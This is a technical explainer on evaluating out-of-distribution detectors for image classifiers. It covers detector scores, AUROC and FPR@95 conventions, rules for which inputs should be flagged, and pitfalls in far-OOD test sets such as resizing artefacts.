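# Testing out-of-distribution detectors separately on unrelated classes, similar classes and corrupted inputs

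## What an out-of-distribution detector does and how it is scored

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising when an input to a machine-learning model is unlike the data the model learned from. Image classifiers need it because they assign every image to one of a fixed list of classes, even when none of them fits. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a traffic-sign detector that was developed for the European market and is shown a Chinese sign. The detector will still produce an answer, although none of the answers available to it is right.

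An obvious way to detect unfamiliar inputs is to check the classifier's confidence, but this works only partly. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a network trained on handwritten digits and got an average confidence of 91%. But they also found that confidence tends to be lower on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones, so comparing confidence across inputs is informative even when a single value is misleading. Their work gave the field its name, according to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), and their simple detector was still not easy to beat five years later.

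Dozens of other detectors have followed. Their measured performance depends heavily on which unusual images the tester picks. A detector for an animal classifier might flag every photograph of a house number but miss most photographs of animals outside the classifier's classes.

### From pixels to a decision

An image classifier is a stack of layers. The next-to-last layer outputs a vector of numbers h, called the penultimate features. In ResNet-18, a common small network, h has 512 entries. The last layer computes one number per class, called a logit, f_c = w_c·h + b_c, with weights w_c and offsets b_c fixed by training. The class with the largest logit is the prediction. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, p_c = exp(f_c) / Σ_j exp(f_j). Adding the same amount to every logit leaves these probabilities unchanged, so softmax discards the logits' overall level.

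Most of the evidence on detectors comes from classifiers trained on a few standard datasets. ImageNet-1K has about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images, each 32 by 32 pixels, in 10 classes. CIFAR-100 has the same numbers of training and test images in 100 classes.

A detector is added to a classifier and consists of a score S(x) for each image x and a threshold λ. It flags the image when S(x) ≥ λ, so high scores mean unusual. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), the benchmark that much of the field now uses, follows this convention. Many other papers flip the sign so that high means familiar, and readers have to check which convention each paper uses. Developers normally set λ using only in-distribution (ID) images, which come from the same distribution as the training data, so that about 95% of them are not flagged.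 Outliers are not needed to set the threshold this way, but they are needed to measure how good the detector is.

### Eight detectors and what they read

All eight detectors in the table are post-hoc, meaning they work on an already trained classifier without retraining it. In their survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024) separate such methods from those that change how the classifier is trained.

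| Detector | Score (larger means more unusual) | What it works on |
|---|---|---|
| MSP (maximum softmax probability) | −max_c p_c | Logits |
| Maximum logit | −max_c f_c | Logits |
| Energy | −log Σ_c exp(f_c) | Logits |
| Mahalanobis distance | min_c (h − μ_c)ᵀ S⁻¹ (h − μ_c) | Features |
| k-nearest neighbours (KNN) | ‖z − z_(k)‖, where z = h/‖h‖ | Features |
| ViM | α‖r‖ − log Σ_c exp(f_c) | Features, plus logits |
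| ReAct | Energy, after replacing each h_j with min(h_j, t) | Altered activations |
| ASH | Energy, after zeroing the smallest h_j and simplifying the rest | Altered activations |

MSP, maximum logit and energy all rely on the tendency of outliers to produce flatter logits, with a lower peak and higher values for the other classes. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) documents this pattern.

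A flat output gives a low MSP because no class has a high probability. MSP is less reliable when the classifier has many classes. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019) point out in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* that many ImageNet-1K classes look alike, so the classifier spreads its probability over several of them. An ordinary photograph then gets a low MSP because its exact class is hard to determine. To address this, they skipped the softmax and used the largest logit as the score.

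Energy keeps the whole logit vector. The log-sum-exp in its formula is a smoothed maximum, in which the largest logit dominates and the others add a little. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, show how it relates to MSP. Writing E for the energy, a line of algebra gives

log MSP = max_c f_c + E.

Familiar images usually have a high maximum logit and a low (very negative) energy, so the two terms partly cancel and some of the signal is lost. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with two images put through a CIFAR-10 network. The top softmax probability was 1.0 for a real CIFAR-10 image and 0.99 for an image of a house number. Their energies were −11.19 and −7.11, far enough apart to set a threshold between them.

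Liu and colleagues also argue that energy is aligned with the probability density of the input, but the usual training loss does not guarantee this. The loss depends only on differences between logits, so a network could raise every logit of an image by the same amount, changing its energy without changing the loss. Energy therefore relies on the empirical regularity that trained networks give familiar images larger logits. It can also mislead in small ways, because the energy formula counts an outlier's raised lower logits as evidence that the image is familiar. Energy is still a common starting point. *TriScore* (2026) builds on it after subtracting each class's average logit, because some classes have high logits whatever the image shows.

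*A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018) presents the Mahalanobis detector, which models the training features of each class as a Gaussian with its own mean μ_c and a covariance matrix S shared by all classes. The score is the squared distance from h to the nearest mean, scaled by S so that a given distance counts for more in directions where the training features vary less.

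The name refers to more than one detector. Lee and colleagues' full method also perturbs the input and combines scores from several layers, and these additions helped a great deal in their 2018 experiments. In 2023, Zhang and colleagues compared single-layer and multi-layer versions and found the multi-layer version worse on all four of their benchmarks. They list the 2018 paper among those that tuned settings on test images, which may explain part of the reversal.

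KNN drops the Gaussian assumption. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) found that the features of each class failed a normality test. Their detector rescales every feature vector to length one and measures the distance from the test image to its k-th nearest training image, with k = 50 for CIFAR-10 and 200 for CIFAR-100. An image with few training images around it gets a high score. The detector needs memory to store the feature vectors it searches.

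ViM uses both the features and the logits. Training features vary mostly along a limited number of directions, and r is the part of h that lies outside the space those directions span. ViM multiplies the length of r by a constant α to put it on the same scale as the logits, then treats the result as the logit of one extra class, roughly "none of the above". The score is that class's softmax probability. The table gives a simpler formula that ranks images identically, so it works equally well with a threshold.

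ReAct and ASH alter the activations h, recompute the logits and usually finish with the energy score. ReAct lowers any entry of h above a limit t to t. The idea is that an outlier can cause a few abnormally large activations, which inflate the logits and make the image look familiar. *FodFoM* (2024), which trains classifiers on synthetic outliers, uses ReAct for its final score because it limits these activations.

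ASH instead removes a large share of the activations, the smallest ones, and simplifies those that remain. The ASH-B variant sets all the remaining activations to the same value, chosen so that their sum equals the total before the removal. The rough idea is that the prediction for a familiar image depends on a few strong activations, so it stays the same after the removal, while the prediction for an outlier depends more on the weak ones.

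*ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023) groups detectors differently, placing ReAct, ASH and ViM with the feature-based ones because all three operate on the penultimate layer. This report keeps ReAct and ASH out of that group because their final scores still come from logits.

### New classes and changed appearances

An image can differ from the training data in two distinct ways. Let P_tr be the training distribution over images x and labels y, and P_te the test distribution.

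*Semantic shift* is a change of class in which the test labels Y_te and the training labels Y_tr do not overlap, so P_tr(y) = 0 for every y in Y_te.

*Covariate shift* is a change in the appearance of inputs between training and testing that does not change their class. Formally, P_tr(x) ≠ P_te(x), while P_tr(y|x) = P_te(y|x). Hodge and colleagues give the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night.

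The notation for covariate shift can't always be taken literally. A heavily blurred photograph may have had no chance of appearing in the training data, in which case P_tr(y|x) has no definite value for it. The notation is meant to convey that a human labeller would still give the picture the same label. Semantic shift nearly always changes P(x) too, since pictures of new things look different, so the two kinds of shift are distinguished by whether the true class is one of the training classes.

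Test sets fall into three families according to how they mix these shifts. A CIFAR-10 classifier, whose classes include dogs, birds and trucks, can serve for all of them:

- **Far-OOD** images differ strongly in both class and appearance. A photograph of a house number from the SVHN dataset is one.
- **Near-OOD** images belong to new classes but resemble the training data. An apple from CIFAR-100 qualifies: CIFAR-10 has no apples, yet both datasets come from the same larger collection of small photographs, so the picture looks like a CIFAR-10 picture in every other way.
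- **Corruption shift** is covariate shift made by degrading images of known classes. A CIFAR-10 dog with blur added is still a dog.

Researchers disagree about whether a detector should flag that blurred dog, so the same image is an outlier in some tests and an ID image in others. An *outlier* is therefore any input that the detector is supposed to flag in the evaluation being discussed.

### AUROC, worked by hand

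The standard measure of a detector is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve has one point for each threshold. Its height is the share of positives that the detector catches (the true-positive rate), and its horizontal position is the share of negatives that it wrongly counts as positive (the false-positive rate). The area under the curve equals the probability that a random outlier gets a more unusual score than a random ID image, with ties counting as half. A detector that guesses gets 50% and a perfect one gets 100%. As Hendrycks and Gimpel note, AUROC is the same whichever class is called "positive", as long as the sign of the scores is flipped along with the labels, because every comparison then has the same result.

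Suppose four ID images score 1, 3, 4 and 6, and four outliers score 2, 5, 7 and 9. There are 16 pairs of one outlier with one ID image. The outlier at 2 scores higher than one ID image, the outlier at 5 scores higher than three, and the outliers at 7 and 9 each score higher than all four. The outlier has the higher score in 1 + 3 + 4 + 4 = 12 of the 16 pairs, so the AUROC is 75%.

No threshold entered into this, and neither did the size of the gaps. Replacing the 9 with 900 would change nothing.

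### The mixture rule

Suppose the outliers at 7 and 9 are far-OOD and those at 2 and 5 are near-OOD. Against the same four ID images, the far-OOD pair scores higher in all 8 comparisons, an AUROC of 100%. The near-OOD pair scores higher in 4 of 8, an AUROC of 50%, which is chance level. The merged AUROC of 75% is the mean of the two.

This holds in general, because AUROC is an average over pairs. Write A(I, O) for the AUROC of an ID set I against an outlier set O. Every pair involving a member of O belongs to exactly one of the subsets O₁ and O₂ that make up O, so the count of wins simply splits. With n₁ and n₂ images in the subsets,

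A(I, O) = [n₁ A(I, O₁) + n₂ A(I, O₂)] / (n₁ + n₂).

With a fixed ID set, then, the AUROC on merged outlier sets is the mean of the separate AUROCs, weighted by set size. If the toy test had six far images instead of two, all scoring above 6, the merged AUROC would be (6 × 100 + 2 × 50) / 8 = 87.5%, even though the detector would be no better on either set. In Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, the near-OOD outliers for ImageNet-1K come from two datasets, SSB-hard with 49,000 images and NINCO with 5,879. Merging the images would give SSB-hard 89% of the weight. Zhang and colleagues instead average the two AUROCs, which gives each set equal weight.

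The same argument works on the ID side. Some evaluations, called full-spectrum, count both clean images and covariate-shifted images of known classes as ID and ask the detector to accept them all. For a fixed outlier set, the AUROC is then the mean over the ID subsets, again weighted by size. When both sides are mixtures, it is a weighted mean over every combination. Suppose the ID images at 1 and 3 are clean and those at 4 and 6 are blurred:

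| | Far outliers (7, 9) | Near outliers (2, 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean ID (1, 3) | 100% | 75% |
| Blurred ID (4, 6) | 100% | 25% |

Each cell covers four pairs, and the plain mean of the cells is still 75%. One cell is well below chance, which the pooled score does not show.

### FPR@95 and its two meanings

AUROC averages over all thresholds, but a deployed detector uses only one. Papers therefore usually report FPR@95 as well, which is the false-positive rate at the threshold where the true-positive rate is 95%. Unlike AUROC, FPR@95 depends on whether in-distribution or out-of-distribution inputs count as positive, and papers use both conventions.

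When in-distribution (ID) images are the positive class, the tester sets the threshold so that 95% of them pass and reports the share of outliers that also pass, called FPR@95. Liu and colleagues and Sun and colleagues use this convention. Lee and colleagues instead report the share of outliers caught at the same threshold, so their 90.9% corresponds to an FPR@95 of 9.1%.

Zhang and colleagues treat **outliers as the positive class**. They set the threshold so that the detector catches 95% of outliers, then report the share of ID images that it wrongly flags.

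On the toy scores, the two definitions of FPR@95 give different results for the same detector and images. Each group has only four images, so reaching 95% on a group means classifying all four correctly. Passing every ID image requires a threshold just above 6, which misses the outliers at 2 and 5, for an FPR@95 of 50%. Catching every outlier requires a threshold of 2, which flags the ID images at 3, 4 and 6, for an FPR@95 of 75%.

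The conventions also behave differently when outlier sets are merged. With ID positive and a fixed ID set, the threshold doesn't depend on the outliers, so the mixture rule still applies: 0% of the far outliers and 100% of the near ones are accepted as ID, and the merged figure is 50%. With outliers positive, the outliers determine the threshold. The far pair alone gives 0% and the near pair alone gives 75%, but the merged set gives 75% rather than the mean of 37.5%, because the hardest outliers lower the threshold for the whole set. When the mixture is on the ID side, only the outlier-positive figure averages. A published FPR@95 can't be converted from one convention to the other without the underlying scores.

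## Deciding which unusual inputs should be flagged

Which test images a detector should flag depends on what the tester wants it to detect. For example, a tester looking for new kinds of object wouldn't want it to flag a blurred photo of a dog from CIFAR-10, but one checking a camera for a dirty lens would. Another may want the photo flagged only if the classifier no longer outputs "dog".

### Four rules, four images

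Researchers have used four rules for labelling the images in a test:

- **New-class detection** flags images whose class is not one of the training classes. The usual tests contain no blurred or otherwise altered images of known classes.
- **Shift detection** flags any departure from the training data, so the blurred dog counts as an outlier.
- **Full-spectrum detection** flags new classes and accepts known classes whatever they look like.
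- **Failure detection** flags whatever the classifier gets wrong. New classes always count, because none of the available answers is right for them.

The table applies each rule to four images and to one set of made-up scores, where higher means more unusual.

| | Clean dog | Blurred dog, classified correctly | Blurred dog, misclassified | Unknown animal | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Score* | 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 | |
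| New-class detection | Accept | Not in the test | Not in the test | Flag | 100% |
| Shift detection | Accept | Flag | Flag | Flag | 100% |
| Full-spectrum detection | Accept | Accept | Accept | Flag | 33% |
| Failure detection | Accept | Accept | Flag | Flag | 75% |

This imaginary detector reacts more strongly to blur than to an unknown animal. That counts as correct in shift detection but as an error in full-spectrum detection, so one paper could report 100% and another 33% for the same scores on the same pictures.

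In the table, the classifier labels the clean dog correctly. If it instead mistook the clean dog for a cat, failure detection would flag the image, but the other three rules would still accept it. Ordinary ID images that the classifier gets wrong, like this one, turn out to matter a lot.

### Arguments for and against each rule

The traditional goal is new-class detection, which means flagging test samples from outside the training categories. Lu and colleagues define the whole field this way, and *UNI-OOD*, a paper at the 2026 CVPR computer-vision conference, uses essentially the same definition. A practical advantage is that the labels don't depend on the classifier, so the same test can be used for every model. *ImageNet-OOD*, by Yang and colleagues, lists data collection and continual learning (adding classes to a system over time) as uses for new-class detection.

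Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) raise the main objection in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*. They consider it unrealistic, for most applications, to assume that classifiers fail only on new classes and never on unfamiliar-looking images of familiar classes. This is a good objection to the many papers that justify new-class detection on safety grounds. It is much weaker against someone collecting photographs of unknown species, because a misclassified photograph of a known species does not show a new one.

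It can also be unclear whether an input belongs to a new class. Yang and colleagues give the example of a classifier with only two classes, dogs and vehicles. It may in effect have learned to separate animals from vehicles, in which case a cat could count as either a new class or an unusual example of an old one. Testers can avoid such cases by choosing the new classes by hand, as Yang and colleagues did for their own dataset, but a deployed system will still receive them.

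Shift detection goes back to Generalized ODIN (2020), a detector by Hsu and colleagues, who counted all covariate-shifted images as outliers. In *Expecting The Unexpected* (2023), Guille-Escuret, Noël and colleagues give a fuller defence of flagging many kinds of shift. They accept that classifying shifted images correctly is often better than flagging them, but argue that this is hard and that flagging them reliably may be easier. Making a classifier more robust may also reduce its accuracy on ordinary images, though they note that researchers disagree about this. Many detectors avoid this risk because they leave the classifier unchanged.

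An operator may need to separate computer-generated pictures from real ones even when the classifier labels both correctly. Other images have no single right label. A system that screens for dangerous objects could label a picture of a knife next to a hat as "hat" and let it through as safe. The BROAD benchmark therefore covers five kinds of shift: new classes, adversarial attacks, synthetic images, corruptions and images with several labels.

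Flagging every shifted input discards the ones the model would have classified correctly. *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Averly and Chao, 2023) measured this on ImageNet-R, a collection of cartoons, paintings and other renditions of ImageNet classes. ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network, classified 36.2% of these images correctly. A version pretrained with CLIP, a method that learns from captioned images, classified 60.6% correctly.

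Averly and Chao also found that shift detection gets harder as the classifier improves. They set the MSP threshold to accept 95% of ordinary ImageNet images and measured how many ImageNet-R images it also accepted. It accepted 71.6% with ResNet-50, 92.3% with the CLIP version, and 96.1% with a larger CLIP network that classified 87.7% of the ImageNet-R images correctly. This makes sense, since a classifier that classifies cartoons correctly tends to be confident about them, which makes them hard to distinguish from ordinary images by confidence score.

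BROAD partly anticipates the objection by labelling its corrupted images in two ways. One version treats every corrupted image as an input to flag. The other compares corrupted images that the classifier gets wrong with clean images that it gets right, so the correctly classified blurred dog is left out of the test. Detectors are then no longer penalized for accepting corrupted images that the classifier gets right, but the task becomes mostly failure detection. Pure shift detection is easiest to defend where the change itself matters, as with synthetic images.

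In *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022) argue that detectors should accept shifted images of familiar classes. Machine learning aims to generalise beyond the training data, and they think that flagging a familiar class for looking different works against that aim. One of their benchmarks simulates a system that diagnoses COVID-19 from chest X-rays. Its training images come from one source, and the detector must accept chest X-rays from other hospitals or machines while flagging bone X-rays and CT scans.

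Accepting all shifted images means accepting the classifier's mistakes on them. In Averly and Chao's tests, ResNet-50 was right on only 24.1% of ImageNet-Sketch, a set of drawings of the ImageNet classes. A perfect full-spectrum detector would still accept the other three quarters, which the classifier mislabelled. Leaving those errors to be fixed in the classifier and using the detector only to find new classes is reasonable during development, but it doesn't help an operator who has to use the classifier as it is.

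In failure detection, Averly and Chao label an image "accept" if the classifier predicts its true class and "reject" otherwise. They treat two of the other rules as special cases. Flagging every shifted image is correct if the classifier is always right on ordinary images and always wrong on shifted ones. Accepting every shifted image of a known class is correct if the classifier is right on all of them. Real classifiers fall between these two cases, so which images should be flagged depends on the model.

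This dependence makes benchmarking awkward. Replacing the classifier may change whether the blurred dog should be flagged, so detectors tested on different classifiers are effectively scored against different labels. Averly and Chao left out ReAct for a similar reason: clipping activations can change the classifier's predictions, and with them the labels. Still, labels tied to the classifier suit an operator, who deploys one particular classifier and wants to know about its errors. Comparisons between models are still possible, but they need to report the classifier's accuracy alongside the detector's score.

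Failure detection also combines several causes of error, so a good overall score could come mostly from detecting misclassified images of known classes. Averly and Chao address this by reporting results separately for misclassified ordinary images, shifted images and new classes. MSP was generally the best of their five detectors on the first two groups, but no detector was consistently best on new classes.

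They also suggest an easy change, which is to set the threshold so that it accepts 95% of the *correctly classified* ID images instead of the usual 95% of all ID images. Correctly classified images tend to get scores that mark them as more familiar, so the threshold can be stricter. With ResNet-50, all five detectors then accepted fewer images of new classes, and MSP improved the most. The stricter threshold also rejects more ID images overall, but most of the extra rejections are images that the classifier had got wrong.

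### The winner changes with the job

Changing the rule for which inputs to flag can reverse the ranking of two detectors on the same images. In 2023 Yang and colleagues tested nine detectors on 13 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet-1K. They used the 31,807 images of ImageNet-OOD as outliers, which belong to new classes but closely resemble ImageNet photographs. Maximum logit beat MSP at new-class detection, 80.5% to 79.8%, but lost to it at failure detection, 84.1% to 86.9%.

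The new classes are outliers under both rules, so this may seem odd. Splitting the ID images into those the classifier got right and those it got wrong explains it. Each of the first three columns below gives the AUROC for one kind of pair, and the last two give the overall results.

| Detector | Correct ID vs new class | Misclassified ID vs new class | Correct ID vs misclassified ID | New-class detection | Failure detection |
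|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 86.9% | 54.7% | 86.4% | 79.8% | 86.9% |
| Maximum logit | 86.3% | 61.8% | 77.7% | 80.5% | 84.1% |
| Energy | 85.4% | 62.4% | 76.2% | 79.9% | 83.1% |

New-class detection tests how well a detector ranks in-distribution (ID) images as more familiar than images from new classes. Maximum logit is slightly worse at this than maximum softmax probability (MSP) when the ID image is correctly classified, but 7.1 points better when it is misclassified. Failure detection leaves out pairs of a misclassified ID image and a new-class image, because both should be flagged. It instead tests how well a detector ranks correctly classified ID images as more familiar than misclassified ones, and maximum logit is 8.7 points worse than MSP on this test.

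The mixture rule reproduces all four overall figures to within 0.3 points, so the split accounts for essentially the whole reversal. If the networks classify 77% of the ID images correctly, the rule gives new-class AUROCs of 0.77 × 86.9 + 0.23 × 54.7 = 79.5% for MSP and 0.77 × 86.3 + 0.23 × 61.8 = 80.7% for maximum logit. For failure detection, the outliers are the 31,807 new-class images plus the misclassified ID images, about 11,500 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. Weighting by those numbers gives 86.8% for MSP and 84.0% for maximum logit.

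So maximum logit's advantage comes from treating misclassified images as familiar. This is probably because, unlike MSP, it can stay high when similar classes have similarly high logits. That helps in detecting whether an object belongs to a known class but hurts in detecting whether the classifier picked the right one, since close logits are a sign of a possible error.

Yang and colleagues describe this as the opposite of what a tool for catching failures should do. That's fair, but the new-class gain is real, though small. A misclassified dog still belongs to a known class, so a tester looking for new classes should want it accepted. The loss at failure detection is more consistent. MSP beat the other eight detectors in all of Yang and colleagues' five failure tests, and its lead over maximum logit ranged from 0.8 to 7.2 points, with the largest gap on ImageNet-R.

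### Do detectors answer the wrong question?

A more radical criticism is that no choice of rule will fix the standard detectors. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that a classifier trained only on known classes need not learn what separates them from everything else. Feature-based detectors measure whether an image's features are far from the training features, and logit-based detectors measure whether the classifier is uncertain which known label to assign. Neither directly tests whether the image comes from a different distribution.

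In their simplest example, Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on the airplane, cat and truck classes of CIFAR-10. It reached 95% accuracy without ever having to distinguish cats from dogs. When it was given dog images, their features were very close to those of cats, and the Mahalanobis detector got an AUROC of 53.7%. A smaller network trained only on cars and trucks confidently classified many dogs as trucks.

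For larger models, Li and colleagues used an oracle, a linear classifier trained on the features of both ID images and outliers. A real detector never sees the outliers in advance, so they used the oracle to represent the best performance any feature-based method could achieve. Even with features from ViT-G/14 DINOv2, a very large network pretrained on internet-scale data, the oracle's AUROC on ImageNet against ImageNet-OOD was more than 5 points below perfect, a gap they call irreducible.

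Actual detectors fall further short, largely because they have no way to select the right features. When Li and colleagues restricted the Mahalanobis detector to the most useful directions in feature space for each outlier set, its AUROC rose by more than 10 points on average. But the useful directions differed between sets, and those chosen for ImageNet-OOD made the detector worse on photographs of textures and on iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs.

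The logit-based detectors struggled to separate ImageNet photographs that show several known classes, and so have high label uncertainty, from ImageNet-OOD, with an AUROC of only around 60%. They also performed close to chance on images from the "striped" class of the textures dataset, because the networks were so confident about them. Across 14 models and three outlier sets, MSP had an average FPR@95 of 66.5% with ID as the positive class, so about two thirds of outliers were accepted as ID.

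Li and colleagues then go through the usual fixes:

- **Adding an "unseen" class.** They trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "unseen". It recognised bottles and cans as unseen but had trouble with hamsters and mice, which are closer to the known classes.
- **Outlier exposure**, which trains the classifier to be unsure on a set of example outliers. It helped on most new-class tests but cut a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy on shifted images of known classes by more than 10%. Anyone who wants both good new-class detection and a robust classifier has to check for this trade-off.
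- **Measuring uncertainty about the model's parameters.** This uncertainty shrinks as training data accumulates and vanishes in the limit, but outliers don't stop existing.
- **Modelling the density p(x) of the training data.** To rank images by how likely they are to be outliers, a detector needs the ratio p(x|OOD)/p(x), and the density is only half of it.

Their one-dimensional example shows that a better density model can be a worse outlier detector. ID data follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and outliers follow one with mean 2, both with variance 1. A perfect density model of the ID data ranks points by their distance from 0, which gives an AUROC of 85.5%. A very poor model whose mean approaches minus infinity ranks larger values as more unusual and gets 92.1%, the best possible here.

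The example also shows a weakness in the argument. When the outliers move from 2 to −2, the terrible model drops to 7.9%, while the accurate one stays at 85.5%. The best detector depends on where the outliers are, so asking whether an input comes from a different distribution doesn't fully specify the task either. Li and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that the user decides what counts as OOD. If so, whether a detector answers the wrong question depends on what the user wants to flag.

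Part of this criticism does not apply to failure detection. A detector meant to find new classes should not flag a photograph that contains several known classes, but an operator who wants to catch errors may want it flagged, and BROAD treats such images as outliers. Whether the classifier is unsure of the label is closely related to whether it is wrong, which is consistent with MSP's score of 86.4% at separating correctly classified from misclassified ImageNet images. However, a dog that a network confidently classifies as a truck is a missed outlier under all four rules.

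"Irreducible" is also too strong for what the oracle measures. The oracle is linear, so a nonlinear detector such as KNN could in principle separate images that it can't. The limit also applies only to one network's features, which change with training. Li and colleagues themselves find that larger models and broader pretraining generally help, although slowly on ImageNet-OOD. The sharpest improvement on that dataset should be interpreted cautiously, because it came from networks that had already been trained on the "new" classes through ImageNet-21K, the larger collection that ImageNet-OOD's images come from.

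## Building a test set of unrelated images

The easiest way to build a far-OOD set is to reuse a dataset collected for another purpose. For example, a tester with a CIFAR-10 classifier can score photographs of house numbers alongside the CIFAR-10 test images and compute the AUROC.

The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a dataset whose classes don't overlap with the training classes.
2. Look through it for images that show a training class anyway, and remove them.
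3. Bring the outliers to the resolution and file format of the ID images, using the same resizing code.
4. Before running any detector, check whether a crude pixel statistic already separates the two sets.

These steps sound trivial, but widely used test sets have failed at each of the first three.

### The usual choices

Zhang and colleagues use MNIST, SVHN, Textures and Places365 as far-OOD sets for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. For ImageNet they use iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O.

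| Outlier set | Contents | What differs besides class |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | No colour, plain black background |
| SVHN | Cropped photographs of house numbers | Little detail, no wider scene |
| Textures | 5,640 images of 47 patterns, such as "striped" | The pattern often fills the frame |
| Places365 | Photographs of scenes | Wide views, often with no single subject |
| iNaturalist | 10,000 photographs of 110 plant species | Mostly foliage and flowers |
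| OpenImage-O | 17,632 varied photographs that human labellers judged to be outliers | Fairly little, apart from the source |

Zhang and colleagues leave out 1,305 of the 36,500 Places365 images because they overlap with CIFAR classes. They also set aside 1,763 OpenImage-O images for tuning detectors, which leaves 15,869 for the test.

Simple pictures are usually easier to flag. *Layer Adaptive Deep Neural Networks for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2022) reports better detection on SVHN and Textures than on photographs with complex backgrounds or several objects. This is why Places365 is the difficult set in the CIFAR group. In *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), the Mahalanobis detector on CIFAR-10 scores between 90.1% and 92.7% on the other three far sets but only 84.9% on Places365, about the same as its 84.8% on TinyImageNet, a near-OOD set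 of small photographs of objects.

ImageNet's 1,000 classes cover so many subjects that Zhang and colleagues found it hard to say which new classes are unrelated to them, so they sorted the outlier sets into near and far by how well detectors performed on each. High far-OOD scores on ImageNet therefore result partly from how the group was chosen. In the first version of the benchmark, *OpenOOD* (2022), Yang, Wang and colleagues had put iNaturalist and OpenImage-O in the near group and Textures, MNIST and SVHN in the far group. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) follows the newer grouping but puts MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (small grey pictures of clothing) in a separate category called "extreme". Anyone comparing far-OOD averages between papers has to check which sets went into them.

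### Why far sets are easy

An unrelated image belongs to a new class, and it usually also differs from the training data in brightness, contrast, colours and fine detail. A detector that responds only to these low-level differences can get an excellent score without being able to recognise a new class.

In their paper on full-spectrum detection, Yang and colleagues built a detector that does almost exactly this. They trained a small network, LeNet-5, on the handwritten digits of MNIST. The first layer of such a network applies a set of filters to the image, and each filter produces a grid of numbers called a channel. Yang and colleagues kept only the mean and standard deviation of each channel:

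μ_c = (1/HW) Σ_h,w z_c,h,w and σ_c = √[(1/HW) Σ_h,w (z_c,h,w − μ_c)²],

where z_c,h,w is the value of channel c at row h and column w of a grid with H rows and W columns. These averages discard the position of everything in the picture, so they describe its style and carry very little information about which object it shows. Yang and colleagues then fitted a mixture of Gaussians to the statistics of the training images and treated low density as unusual.

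On the merged far-OOD sets (Textures, CIFAR-10, TinyImageNet and Places365), this detector got an AUROC of 99.96%, compared with 98.77% for MSP. On notMNIST, a set of letters in a similar visual style, it got 99.79%, compared with 88.77% for MSP.

Two further results from the same paper support the idea that the detector relied on style. When Yang and colleagues added digits from SVHN and from a postal dataset to the ID side, so that the detector had to accept digits in other styles, its far-OOD score fell to 72.58%. They also tested a score designed to cancel style information and keep only class information. In the standard test, without the extra digits, it got 94.18% on the far sets and only 77.26% on Textures. It therefore ranked below a detector that mostly ignores class, even though it was designed to recognise new classes.

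All of these results used MNIST as the training data. Its white digits on black are unusually uniform, so first-layer averages may not work as well for CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. If a system only has to reject unrelated images, it may not matter which difference makes the detector flag them, but it does matter when somebody uses the far-OOD score as evidence that the detector will recognise a new class that looks like the training data.

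### Resizing can give the answer away

Sometimes the tester's own software makes the outliers look different from the training images. In *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) needed outliers of CIFAR's size, 32 by 32 pixels, so they made two versions each of TinyImageNet and LSUN, a collection of scenes. They cut small patches out of the images for one version and shrank whole images for the other. The shrunken versions, usually called LSUN-R and TIN-R, became popular outlier sets.

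The resizing had left visible noise. Suppose a program reduces a 256-pixel-wide photograph to 32 pixels by keeping one pixel from every 8-by-8 block. Neighbouring pixels in the result were eight pixels apart in the original, so the colour jumps between them. This is called aliasing, and better resizing methods reduce it by averaging over each block first.

Tack and colleagues (2020), in *CSI*, showed how much the noise mattered with a detector that uses no neural network. They added up the squared differences between neighbouring pixels of an image, a quantity called total variation, and scored the image by how far this sum was from the training average. The results with CIFAR-10 as the ID set were:

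| Outliers | AUROC of the smoothness score |
|---|---|
| LSUN, original resized version | 95.7% |
| ImageNet subset, original resized version | 90.5% |
| LSUN, rebuilt with proper resizing | 44.1% |
| ImageNet subset, rebuilt with proper resizing | 52.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 52.1% |
| SVHN | 85.9% |

The rebuilt sets contain different photographs from the originals, so the comparison doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of resizing. *Out of Distribution Detection via Neural Network Anchoring* (2022) comes closer by resizing LSUN images in several ways. It reports that the keep-one-pixel method matches LSUN-R most closely, and that existing detectors have unusually low false-positive rates on images resized this way. Zhang and colleagues excluded LSUN-R and TIN-R from their benchmark because resizing artefacts make detection trivial.

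SVHN stayed in the test set, although the smoothness score also does well on it, because house numbers naturally have unusual pixel statistics, whereas the LSUN noise came from a processing error. But a high score on SVHN is no better evidence that a detector recognises new classes than a high score on the noisy LSUN images. The Mahalanobis detector's 91.2% on SVHN in the 2026 results above looks less impressive given that a sum over pixels scores 85.9%.

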